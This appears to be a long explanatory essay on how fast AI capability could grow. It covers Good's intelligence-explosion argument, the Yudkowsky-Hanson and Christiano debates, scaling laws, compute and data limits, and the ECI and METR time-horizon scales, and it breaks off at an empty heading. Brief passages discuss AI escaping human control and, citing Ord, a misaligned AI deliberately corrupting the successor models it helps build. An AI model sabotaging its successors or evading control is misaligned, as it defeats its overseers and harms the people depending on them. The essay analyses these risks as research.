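# How fast AI capability can grow, and the case for slower growth

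## The dispute over how fast AI capability can grow

The capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the range and difficulty of the tasks it can do, and how reliably it does them. Researchers disagree about how quickly capability could rise once AI matches people at most intellectual work, including AI research. Some expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI is improving AI. Others expect slower growth. They argue that research gets harder as it advances, and that building chips and running experiments takes time whether people or AI do the work. Researchers call the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it take-off. A fast take-off lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years to decades.

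AI pessimists expect advanced AI to escape human control or do catastrophic harm. Many fear it mainly because they think its abilities will grow too fast for anyone to manage. For decades, nobody could build the machines this argument was about. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that make them, and they expect AI to take over most of the remaining research work within a few years. Their co-authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of those companies.

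### Good's argument and Yudkowsky's sudden jump

The idea comes from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked as a statistician on Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. The argument that Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, put forward takes only a few lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would, by definition, far outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
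2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Each better machine would also be better at designing its own successor, so the step repeats.
5. Machine intelligence would therefore leave human intelligence far behind.

Good's argument depends most on its fourth premise, which he left implicit, as Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The premise leaves open how much better each machine is than the last, and how long each takes to build. If the second machine improves on the first by 10 percent, the third on the second by 1 percent, the fourth on the third by 0.1 percent, and so on, the sequence can continue forever without getting much past the second machine. Ord therefore uses the term recursive self-improvement for any process in which AI helps to build better AI, including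 one whose gains quickly die away. Whether the gains speed up or die away depends on a condition that economists can write down and partly measure. In some of their models, ability rises to infinity in a finite time, though Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally. The usual claim is that ability might follow such a curve for a while, across a very large range, before something slows its growth.

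Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made the most dramatic version of the argument in 2008, in a long blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He predicted a sudden, local jump in capability, which would take weeks or hours and happen inside a single AI project while the rest of the world stood still. The resulting system would be able to do in a short time technological work that would take people decades. He called this "FOOM".

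His main reason was the loop in Good's fourth premise. An AI that finds a better method of storing memories can install it in itself and then look for the next improvement with a better mind, whereas a person who invents a better tool still thinks with the same brain. Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond instead of spending it. Once an AI can improve itself this way, he argued, progress should either peter out or explode, because growth at a pace comfortable for humans would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He also pointed to hardware, noting that hominid brains took about five million years to grow fivefold, while a successful AI might spread onto thousands of times as many chips in minutes.

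The weakest part of this argument is the claim that the process would miss every intermediate speed. A bond can compound at 2 percent a year or at 200, and nothing in the loop itself fixes the rate. Yudkowsky also held that nobody could calculate the course of such a process in advance, which is hard to reconcile with confidence about its speed. But he wrote in *What I Think, If Not Why* that his argument would still hold if the jump took two years rather than hours. Hanson objected that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of.

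In Kaj Sotala's summary of the debate, Hanson forecast gradual progress spread across many firms and countries. He said the economy is already full of feedback loops, such as more people having more ideas and cheaper transport supporting bigger markets, and none of them has ever let one group take over the world. Useful tools also tend to need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, and no single project has such a community to itself. Yudkowsky replied that those loops are too weak to matter. If a tool accounts for 5 percent of its makers' performance, making the tool 50 percent better makes them only 2.5 percent better. If it accounts for half, the same improvement makes them 25 percent better, and they are far more likely to find another improvement. An AI that does the research itself would belong in the second case. This exchange has held up better than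 most of the debate because it replaces an argument about analogies with a question one can try to answer by measurement, which is how much of AI research AI is doing.

### Bostrom's speeds and kinds of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put these ideas in order in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He distinguished three speeds: a fast take-off takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, a slow one decades or centuries. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, also gives the equation behind his forecast:

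Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, at first because success would attract money and attention. Later the AI would pass a point he called crossover, after which it would supply most of the effort itself. He thought recalcitrance might fall at the same time, since a project could buy more hardware or let its new system read the whole internet. He concluded that a fast or moderate take-off was likely and a slow one remained possible.

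*Superintelligence 6* sets out this argument in ten steps, then questions it. It identifies as most controversial the assumption that, before crossover, a high ratio of effort to resistance will either produce explosive growth by itself or bring crossover close. Its discussion thread adds a sharper objection, that a project would be unlikely to reach human-level AI with its easiest improvements still unused. An AI that can read quickly, for example, would surely have read most of the internet before then. This part of Bostrom's picture has not held up, because developers trained their systems on internet text while those systems were still well short of human level. Most of the gain from reading the internet has therefore already been made.

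Bostrom also asked what "more intelligent" means. According to *Superintelligence 5*, the same group's summary of the preceding chapter, he described three forms of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and grows when someone adds more of them or organises them better. Quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. Digital hardware looks promising for all three because its components run about ten million times faster than neurons and programs are easy to copy.

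Pessimists warn that AI will think thousands of times faster than people, which is speed superintelligence, and that there will be millions of copies of it, which is collective superintelligence. The two are not interchangeable. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding one fact online. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one, because the job does not split well. Members of a group also have to communicate with each other, and companies and governments often react more slowly than the people in them. A group does bring more varied knowledge and approaches, though a single fast mind could in principle try several approaches in turn. Neither form guarantees quality, since a mind that misunderstands a problem may still misunderstand it when it runs faster.

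### Christiano's slow take-off

By 2018 the leading defender of gradual progress was Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Gradual progress in his sense would still be dramatic. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, his proposed test for a slow take-off is that world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent today. Single countries have occasionally grown that fast, but the world economy never has.

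Christiano argued that a worse version of a thing is easier to build than a better one. Before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a very powerful one, which will have transformed much of the economy by the time the incredibly powerful one arrives. He expected the gap between them to last years, so the most powerful systems would arrive in a world that was already strange. Most past technologies fit this pattern, though Christiano granted that nuclear weapons were the biggest exception.

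The best objection Christiano knew of came from evolution. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet humans build rockets and chimpanzees do not, so perhaps a small final improvement can produce an enormous gain in ability. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for technological skill, whereas developers try to make every version of an AI as useful as they can. That seems a fair answer, though it assumes that developers can see which skills matter and train for them directly. Christiano still gave a fast take-off about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of his later debate with Yudkowsky.

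The word "slow" has caused confusion ever since. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that people mistake it for a prediction that powerful AI is far off. In Christiano's account, it can mean nearly the opposite, because AI starts having large effects earlier. The post recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

### How developers build and test AI

Good and Bostrom wrote about machines in general, but the present dispute is about neural networks, the technology behind today's leading systems. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these numbers. A language model, for instance, predicts the next word in a passage of text, and the training program then nudges the parameters in whatever direction would have made the prediction better. This is repeated an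 enormous number of times, and Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more. Inference means running the finished model to answer a question or do a job. Training and inference both use compute, the calculation that chips perform, so a chip that is busy with one is unavailable for the other.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, something scores the attempt, and the training program makes whatever led to a good score more likely next time. This method suits mathematics and coding, where a computer can check an answer quickly. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. Chan and colleagues caution that a model that scores well on benchmarks sometimes doesn't make people more productive at real work.

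Much of the dispute over take-off is about elasticities, even when no one uses the word. Elasticity is an economics term for how strongly one quantity responds to another. If 1 percent more researchers produced 1 percent more research, the elasticity would be one. If it were one half, doubling the researchers would raise output by about 41 percent. The growth models that Ord examines include such an elasticity because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate.

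### The four links

For AI to improve quickly and then transform the world, four things have to hold.

1. Compute and data have to produce capability. Developers have made models more able by training them with more chips and more text. Growth slows if each further gain demands a much larger increase in either.
2. Capability has to produce research output. *Superintelligence 6* imagines Google making its search engine 10 percent faster. If Google's staff spend 0.5 percent of their working time searching, they save 0.05 percent of it, and the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. An AI that could plan experiments, write the code and interpret the results would feed back far more strongly.
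3. Research output has to produce better AI. Later discoveries may be harder to find than earlier ones. Ord also stresses what he calls generation time, the time one trip around the loop takes, which stays long if every new model needs months of training.
4. Capability has to produce effects in the world. An AI may design a drug in an afternoon, but patients still have to take it in trials, and a factory has to make it.

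Each link can weaken without the others. A laboratory might have capable automated researchers who spend most of their time waiting for chips. Or its models might improve quickly while hospitals and power companies change at their usual pace. Chan and colleagues, who take the possibility of an explosion very seriously, accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides, also distinguishes how quickly AI improves from how quickly its impact grows. The two rates can differ, although they are connected because profitable AI attracts investment, which pays for more chips.

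Strength in one area can also make up for weakness in another. Researchers define effective compute as the physical compute used in training multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when reaching a given level of ability takes half as much training compute as before. If a developer uses four times the compute and its algorithms become twice as efficient, effective compute grows eightfold. A shortage of chips therefore slows progress without necessarily stopping it, because more efficient algorithms can still raise effective compute.

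Chan and colleagues offer a thought experiment in favour of a strong loop. AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's human researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower, so they argue that a far larger or faster workforce could matter a great deal. The premise is hard to dispute, but the conclusion does not quite follow, because losing most of an input can cripple a process that would gain little from having more of it. A restaurant would struggle with a tenth of its cooks, but having ten times as many would help little if they all had to share the same stove. The stove is a bottleneck, something that limits total output however much the other inputs improve. A central question in the dispute is whether AI research has such a bottleneck and how limiting it is.

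### When, how fast and how dangerous

People often conflate three questions: when human-level AI will arrive, how fast it will improve afterwards, and how dangerous it will be. Someone can be wrong about one and right about another. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Boys Who Cried AI, an online record of AI predictions, lists that forecast as a failure. But his mistake about the date doesn't affect his argument about what would happen after such a machine was built.

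Good expected an explosion but was not a pessimist, and he wrote that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the case for another combination, in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, could come soon and then improve gradually. On that view, an early start makes a gradual takeoff more likely. Time during the takeoff is also worth more than time before it, so it would make sense to accept an earlier start in exchange for slower growth later.

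Ord lists several ways in which fast self-improvement could make AI more dangerous. Capability might outrun safety research, and large jumps between one model and the next would leave society no chance to learn from the failures of moderately powerful systems. A few months' lead over a rival could also turn into an overwhelming one. Slower growth eases all of these risks. It does much less about another risk he lists, that a single AI with aims its makers never intended could deliberately corrupt the successors it helps to build. The AI could do this over ten years as well as over ten weeks.

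Even a slow take-off in Christiano's sense would bring enormous changes within a few years, and he warned that people could easily mishandle them. A model good enough to help design both viruses and vaccines would be dangerous even if it never improved again. Chan and colleagues observe that AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person.

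## How capability rises with compute and data

Researchers have measured the first of the four links most thoroughly. Their main tool is the scaling law, an equation that predicts how well a language model will perform from its size, the amount of text it is trained on and the compute used to train it. These equations have held over a very wide range of compute. They also show that each further gain takes far more compute and data than the one before, which is why people cite them both for and against rapid progress.

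### The Chinchilla formula

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To score it, researchers look up the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the result over a large body of text. This average is the loss, and lower is better. A model with a loss of 2 does as well as one that always narrows the next token down to e², or about 7.4, equally likely options.

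Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first influential scaling laws for language models in 2020. They found that loss fell smoothly as compute grew, and they advised developers to use most of any extra compute for bigger models. For ten times the compute, they recommended 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this advice in 2022, after training more than 400 models, and concluded that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, on the same compute budget by training on more than four times as much text.

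Developers now do a great deal besides predicting text, but Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, still treat Hoffmann's equation as the basic model of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

- L is the loss.
- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
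- E is the irreducible error, the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. People could finish most sentences in several ways, and no predictor can know which one a writer chose. Hoffmann's team estimated E at 1.69.
- A / N^α is the extra loss that comes from having a finite model. They estimated A at 406.4 and α at 0.34.
- B / D^β is the extra loss that comes from having a finite amount of text, with B at 410.7 and β at 0.28.

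Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. A developer with ten times the compute can therefore multiply both N and D by about 3.2, the square root of ten. Starting from Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives these values:

| Training compute | Loss from model size | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
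| 10 times as much | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |
| 100 times as much | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by about 0.07, or less than 4 percent, and the second lowers it by about 0.05. Each tenfold increase eliminates about 29 percent of the remaining loss above the irreducible 1.69. We cannot tell from the formula alone which of these percentages matters, because it has no term for what a model can do.

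### From loss to ability

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale of ability. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) described the method behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They found that capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, so multiplying compute by a given factor adds about the same number of points from any starting level.

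Cunningham and colleagues estimate a slope of about 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute, so multiplying compute by ten adds about 15 points and doubling it adds about 4.5. Fifteen points is three-quarters of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. An increase in compute that barely changes the loss can therefore come with a large change in what a model can do.

Training compute for notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At a slope of 6.5 points per unit of ln(compute), that growth should add 9.0 to 10.5 points a year (6.5 × ln 4 to 6.5 × ln 5).

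This slope may overstate the effect of compute, however, because it comes from comparing many different models, and those with more compute also tend to be newer, with better algorithms and data. Comparing models from a single family largely avoids this problem. Meta trained each generation of its Llama models in several sizes, using the same methods and about the same text for each size. On Epoch AI's scale, the largest Llama 2 model scores 15 points above the smallest, with ten times the compute, as the rule predicts. But the largest Llama 3.1 model scores only 14 points above the smallest with about fifty times the compute, where the rule predicts 25. The scores of small models are quite uncertain, so neither comparison is strong evidence. Together they suggest that tenfold compute adds between 8 and 15 points, in which case growing compute would add about 5 to 10 points a year.

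The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models gained only 6 points a year. So training compute explains a good part of recent progress, but probably not all of it.

### Ord's scaling paradox

Toby Ord has made the most sustained sceptical case about these curves. In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), he pointed out that the straight lines in AI companies' charts usually depend on a logarithmic axis for compute. On an ordinary axis, the same curves show steeply diminishing returns. GPT-3 was visibly better than GPT-2, and GPT-4 than GPT-3, but each step took about 70 times as much compute. In most fields, people would expect to notice a difference after spending 70 times as much, and would consider a method that kept requiring such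 increases a failure.

Ord also worked through the numbers in Kaplan's law, in which loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, compute has to rise as the twentieth power of accuracy, so doubling accuracy takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much compute. The amount of text has to rise as the eleventh power of accuracy, and the number of parameters as the thirteenth. Computer scientists rarely consider a problem tractable when the resources it needs grow anything like this fast.

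The arithmetic is right, but how much it matters depends on whether halving the loss is a sensible goal. In Hoffmann's formula, no amount of compute or data can halve Chinchilla's loss of 1.94, because 1.69 of it is irreducible. Ord treats the later formula as even worse news for scaling, but it could equally well mean that the ratio between two losses is a poor measure of progress, since models have become far more useful while their losses changed little.

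METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled human would need. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) compared the time horizons of OpenAI's models from 2018 to 2025 with the company's total research compute. The two grew at nearly the same rate, so a doubling of compute, along with the better algorithms that arrived over the same period, went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon. Returns to compute therefore look roughly proportional when measured in hours of work, though they look very poor when measured in loss and modest in ECI points. None of these scales is the correct one, and the economic value of an extra hour of time horizon is uncertain.

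Ord accepts much of the reply to his argument. Progress per year has been impressive, even if progress per dollar has not, because companies had room to spend far more. They could fund training runs thousands of times larger than any before, and the prospect of replacing much of human labour justified enormous costs. Profits might also rise much faster than technical scores, in which case the profits from each model could fund the next. But Ord argues that these gains cannot continue indefinitely, because they depend on inputs that cannot keep multiplying like this.

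### How far algorithms have cut the cost

Algorithmic efficiency has grown exponentially, as compute has, but estimates of its growth rate vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell almost threefold a year. Ho and colleagues later estimated sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess was tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lay between twofold and fiftyfold.

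Researchers disagree partly because they are measuring different things. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated 16- to 60-fold progress a year by tracking which model reached each level of ability with the least training compute. Other developers had already reached most of those levels, and catching up is easier than reaching a level first. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, found only about 1.6-fold when he held the training data and model size fixed, which leaves out whatever developers gained from better data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three well-known estimates describe quite different processes, even though they all imply a halving time of six to eight months.

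Another reason for the spread is that researchers usually infer algorithmic progress from the improvement that compute doesn't explain, so their answer depends on how much improvement they attribute to compute. The best models have been gaining 14 points a year. If the slope is 6.5, effective compute must have grown about 8.6-fold a year. Physical compute growing four- to fivefold would account for most of that, and better algorithms and data for only about a twofold gain. With the shallower slope of the Llama 3.1 family, about 3.5, effective compute must have grown more than fiftyfold a year, with algorithms and data contributing 11- to 14-fold. Both accounts fit the observed progress, but a shortage of chips would slow further progress far more if the first is correct.

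Better data may have contributed more to training efficiency than better algorithms in the strict sense. A tenfold yearly gain would mean that training became a million times more efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and Ho finds it hard to believe that changes in model design alone achieved this. Developers have replaced raw web pages with filtered and often machine-written text aimed at the skills they want. They also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's ability with 3 percent of the training compute. But distillation requires a better model to train from, so it helps followers catch up much more than it helps the leader advance.

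Ord argued that a better algorithm cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every level of quality, so compute still rises just as steeply with quality. This may not be quite right, since a few innovations seem to save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. Even if he is right, a saving that recurs every year matters a lot. At a slope of 6.5, a threefold gain in efficiency adds 7 ECI points with no new chips.

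### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Developers can also use compute after pretraining, both for reinforcement learning and to let the finished model reason for longer before it answers. These uses complement each other, because a model learns to make good use of a long chain of reasoning largely through reinforcement learning.

The gains have been large. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's last big model without such training, scores 138 on the ECI, and GPT-5 scores 150. Yet GPT-5 used less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training and applied them to a smaller model. Epoch AI also found that reasoning improved scores on some benchmarks as much as the Transformer did, the network design behind nearly all modern language models.

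Ord thinks this source of progress will diminish quickly. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, he argues that the growth of pretraining stalled around 2024 and that most of the progress since then has come from using more compute each time a model runs. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he compares the two newer methods and finds that a gain that takes 100 times as much inference compute takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

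Ord took these figures from charts that OpenAI released with its o1 and o3 models. The charts show scores on the AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students. *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the online version of the essay, describes how the score rose from about 26 percent to 88 percent as OpenAI increased the compute for reinforcement learning 10,000-fold. OpenAI could afford this only because it had started with so little. In February 2026, Ord guessed that developers could increase this compute about tenfold once more before it matched what they used for pretraining. After that, further increases would add significantly to the total cost.

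The returns are poor partly because a model learns so little from each attempt. In pretraining, the model is corrected on every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write many thousands of tokens before it receives a single score. Ord estimates that this cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of a thousand to a million.

A different drawback of inference is that its cost recurs with every question. Training a model costs the same however many questions it answers, but a model that needs 100 times as much reasoning costs 100 times as much per question. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly, so an answer that is expensive today soon becomes cheap. This weakens the case for a lasting burden, but it is less help to a developer who wants to run thousands of copies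 of its newest model, since that model will be most expensive when the developer has most use for it.

The same reply notes that data on reinforcement learning are thin, which seems the fairest verdict on Ord's 10,000-fold figure. That figure rests mainly on one company's charts and one mathematics contest, whose scores cannot exceed 100 percent. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI companies had published few of their scaling laws for reinforcement learning as of September 2026. The evidence on inference is not much better. Cunningham and colleagues use results from 2023 to estimate how much extra inference compute can substitute for a more capable model. Their range implies that ten times the inference compute adds about 8 to 15 ECI points, similar to the gain from ten times the training compute, but they warn that the estimate is dated and combines two separate studies.

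In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord argues that benchmarks have become a worse guide to general ability because reinforcement learning mainly improves performance on tasks that a computer can check quickly and automatically. Companies train heavily on the kinds of problems that benchmarks contain, and models may improve faster on those problems than on others.

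### The supply of text

Hoffmann's rule requires training text to grow with the square root of compute, so if compute grows four- to fivefold a year, text has to roughly double each year. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the world's usable stock of public human writing is about 300 trillion tokens, but could be anywhere from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025, some of them synthetic (written by other models). If a developer started from there and doubled its text every year, it would reach 300 trillion tokens in roughly three years, an eightfold increase. Over that period, it could raise compute about seventyfold and still follow Hoffmann's rule.

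Running out of new text would not stop progress outright. Developers can train on the same text several times, or make models larger than the rule recommends, though both bring smaller gains. They can also buy or make better data. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, including reinforcement learning environments, which are programs that give a model tasks and score its attempts. In a sense, a model that practises in such an environment makes its own training data. It can attempt a million programming problems without anyone writing the solutions, as long as the tests separate good answers from bad ones.

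Synthetic data is most promising where it is easy to check. A proof checker will reject a faulty proof, but no program can reliably reject a bad business strategy or a misleading history essay. If one model writes such material and another learns from it, nothing removes the first model's mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues add that developers may be able to benefit from filtering the pretraining text only once. They are more hopeful about data for later training, because suppliers can produce more of it when companies pay, and AI systems could help design the training environments.

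People become generally intelligent with far less data than the whole internet. Ord takes this as evidence that much more efficient learning methods exist. If someone discovered one, they could immediately use it in data centres built for today's inefficient methods, and capability might jump. This possibility is in tension with the rest of his case, because the less efficient current methods are, the more a better algorithm could improve on them.

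### Chips and money

The supply of chips shows little sign of slowing so far. Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Spending on chips cannot keep multiplying for long without changing the whole economy. A company that spent $40 billion a year on compute and quadrupled its spending every year would be spending about $2.6 trillion a year after three years and $10 trillion after four, close to a tenth of world output. Cheaper chips allow compute to grow faster than spending, but on their own they would increase compute by far less than fourfold a year.

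OpenAI has argued that growth in compute pays for itself, since more compute makes better models, which bring in revenue that buys more compute. Its charts show its compute and revenue both roughly tripling each year. Ord doubted that compute drove revenue so neatly, and thought it more likely that revenue determined how much compute the company could afford. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies pay for most of their expansion with outside investment rather than sales, so their budgets depend on what investors expect AI to earn.

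A single training run also cannot grow faster than the world's stock of chips forever. That stock grows about 3.3-fold a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold, so those runs have been taking a larger share. Companies can shift some of the chips they already own to training. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other development work. It could devote more to training, but that would leave less for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

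Local opposition can also delay construction, although a company can often build somewhere else. Developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after residents objected, and over the last three years they have abandoned projects worth $85 billion.

### What slower compute growth would do

Whitfill and colleagues tried to calculate how much a slowdown in compute would matter. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute. They also assume that companies improve their algorithms by running experiments, so better algorithms need compute too. Over time, algorithmic efficiency then grows in proportion to the compute available for experiments. A company whose compute grows more slowly loses twice, once through smaller training runs and again through slower algorithmic progress. Since time horizon and compute both grew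 at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model yields a simple rule:

growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of compute

Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. To check the rule, the three researchers looked at families of models that shared the same algorithms but differed in compute. Time horizons rose with compute roughly as the rule predicts, though they levelled off somewhat among the largest models. Part of this levelling disappeared when the researchers corrected for models trained with an inefficient balance of model size and training text.

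The team then applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which the growth of compute slows from about 2028. AI would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the old trend. Those dates assume the model has to succeed half the time. If it has to succeed 80 percent of the time, the delay relative to the old trend is seven years. The most demanding milestones are delayed longest because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown begins.

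The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that compute is the only input to better algorithms. This rules out software-only acceleration, the pessimists' main mechanism, in which AI researchers keep speeding up progress on a fixed stock of chips. An appendix adds research labour as a second input, and slower compute growth then matters less if the research workforce keeps expanding. Automated researchers could make that workforce expand very quickly. Because the forecast assumes that software-only acceleration won't happen, it can't be evidence against it.

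Its other questionable assumption is that time horizons follow the old trend of doubling every seven months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original study, gives OpenAI's o1 model, released in December 2024, a time horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching one working month from there takes eight doublings, which would end in late 2029 at about seven months each. But Ho and colleagues cite evidence that the doubling time had already fallen to about four months during 2024. At that pace, the eight doublings would end in August 2027, before OpenAI's compute growth is due to slow. A slowdown in 2028 could still delay longer horizons and higher reliability.

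METR's researchers expected limits on compute to slow the trend only somewhat, with extra investment in algorithms making up part of the loss. In his discussion with Tremlett in February 2026, Ord also made a fairly moderate forecast. He expected the contribution of growing compute to AI progress to fall by about half, though he thought some new way of using compute might restore it, as reasoning did when pretraining ran into trouble. He thought there might be a slight slowdown in 2026 and a noticeable one from 2027. The slight slowdown had not appeared by September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 166 on the ECI, 11 points above the best model of the previous December. That is a pace of about 14 points a year, the same as before.

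## How fast capability has been rising, and on which tasks

AI capability has no natural unit, so researchers rely on statistical estimates, chiefly the ECI and METR's time horizon. The method used to compute these estimates affects how fast AI appears to improve. Both show very rapid progress, and both depend heavily on tasks whose results a computer can check quickly and automatically, such as writing proofs or programs that come with tests.

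### How the two scales work

A single benchmark stops being useful once the best models score close to 100 percent. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. The statistics resemble those for comparing students who took different exams, when nobody knows in advance how hard each exam was. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows this curve:

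score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model with C equal to D scores 50 percent.
- a is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones.

A program searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores. The models don't all need to have been tested on the same benchmarks, as long as there is enough overlap. The resulting capability numbers have no fixed zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

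If a is 1, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 73 percent, one two units above scores 88 percent, and one three units above scores 95 percent. On this scale, going from 50 to 73 percent is as big an improvement as going from 88 to 95. That equality comes from the curve the statisticians chose, and a slightly different curve might fit the scores about as well while spacing the models differently.

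METR builds its scale from people's working times. It pays software engineers to attempt each task, typically about four times in all, and averages the times of the attempts that succeed. Each AI model then attempts the same tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give METR's original equation:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task and p is the model's chance of completing it, so p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. A higher α means a more able model, and a higher β means the odds fall faster as tasks get longer.

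Imagine a model that completes 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of 16-hour tasks. Its odds fall from 4 to 1 for the short tasks to 1 to 4 for the long ones, which is a factor of 16 over four doublings of task length. The curve through these two results therefore halves the odds at every doubling:

| Human working time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
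| 2 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

With t in hours, α is ln 4 (1.39) and β is ln 2 (0.69). The time horizon is 2^(α/β), or four hours. A newer model with twice the odds of success at every task length would have a horizon of eight hours. In METR's real results, models fail some short tasks and complete some long ones, so a program finds the curve that best fits all the results. To get a doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line.

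A model with a four-hour horizon might need only ten minutes for a task that takes a person four hours, but it fails half of such tasks. The imaginary model above succeeds 80 percent of the time only on one-hour tasks. METR (2026) warns that even this 80 percent horizon is less informative than it looks, because the fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the curve flattens, and its 80 percent horizon can fall even though the model hasn't become worse at anything.

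### The trends up to November 2026

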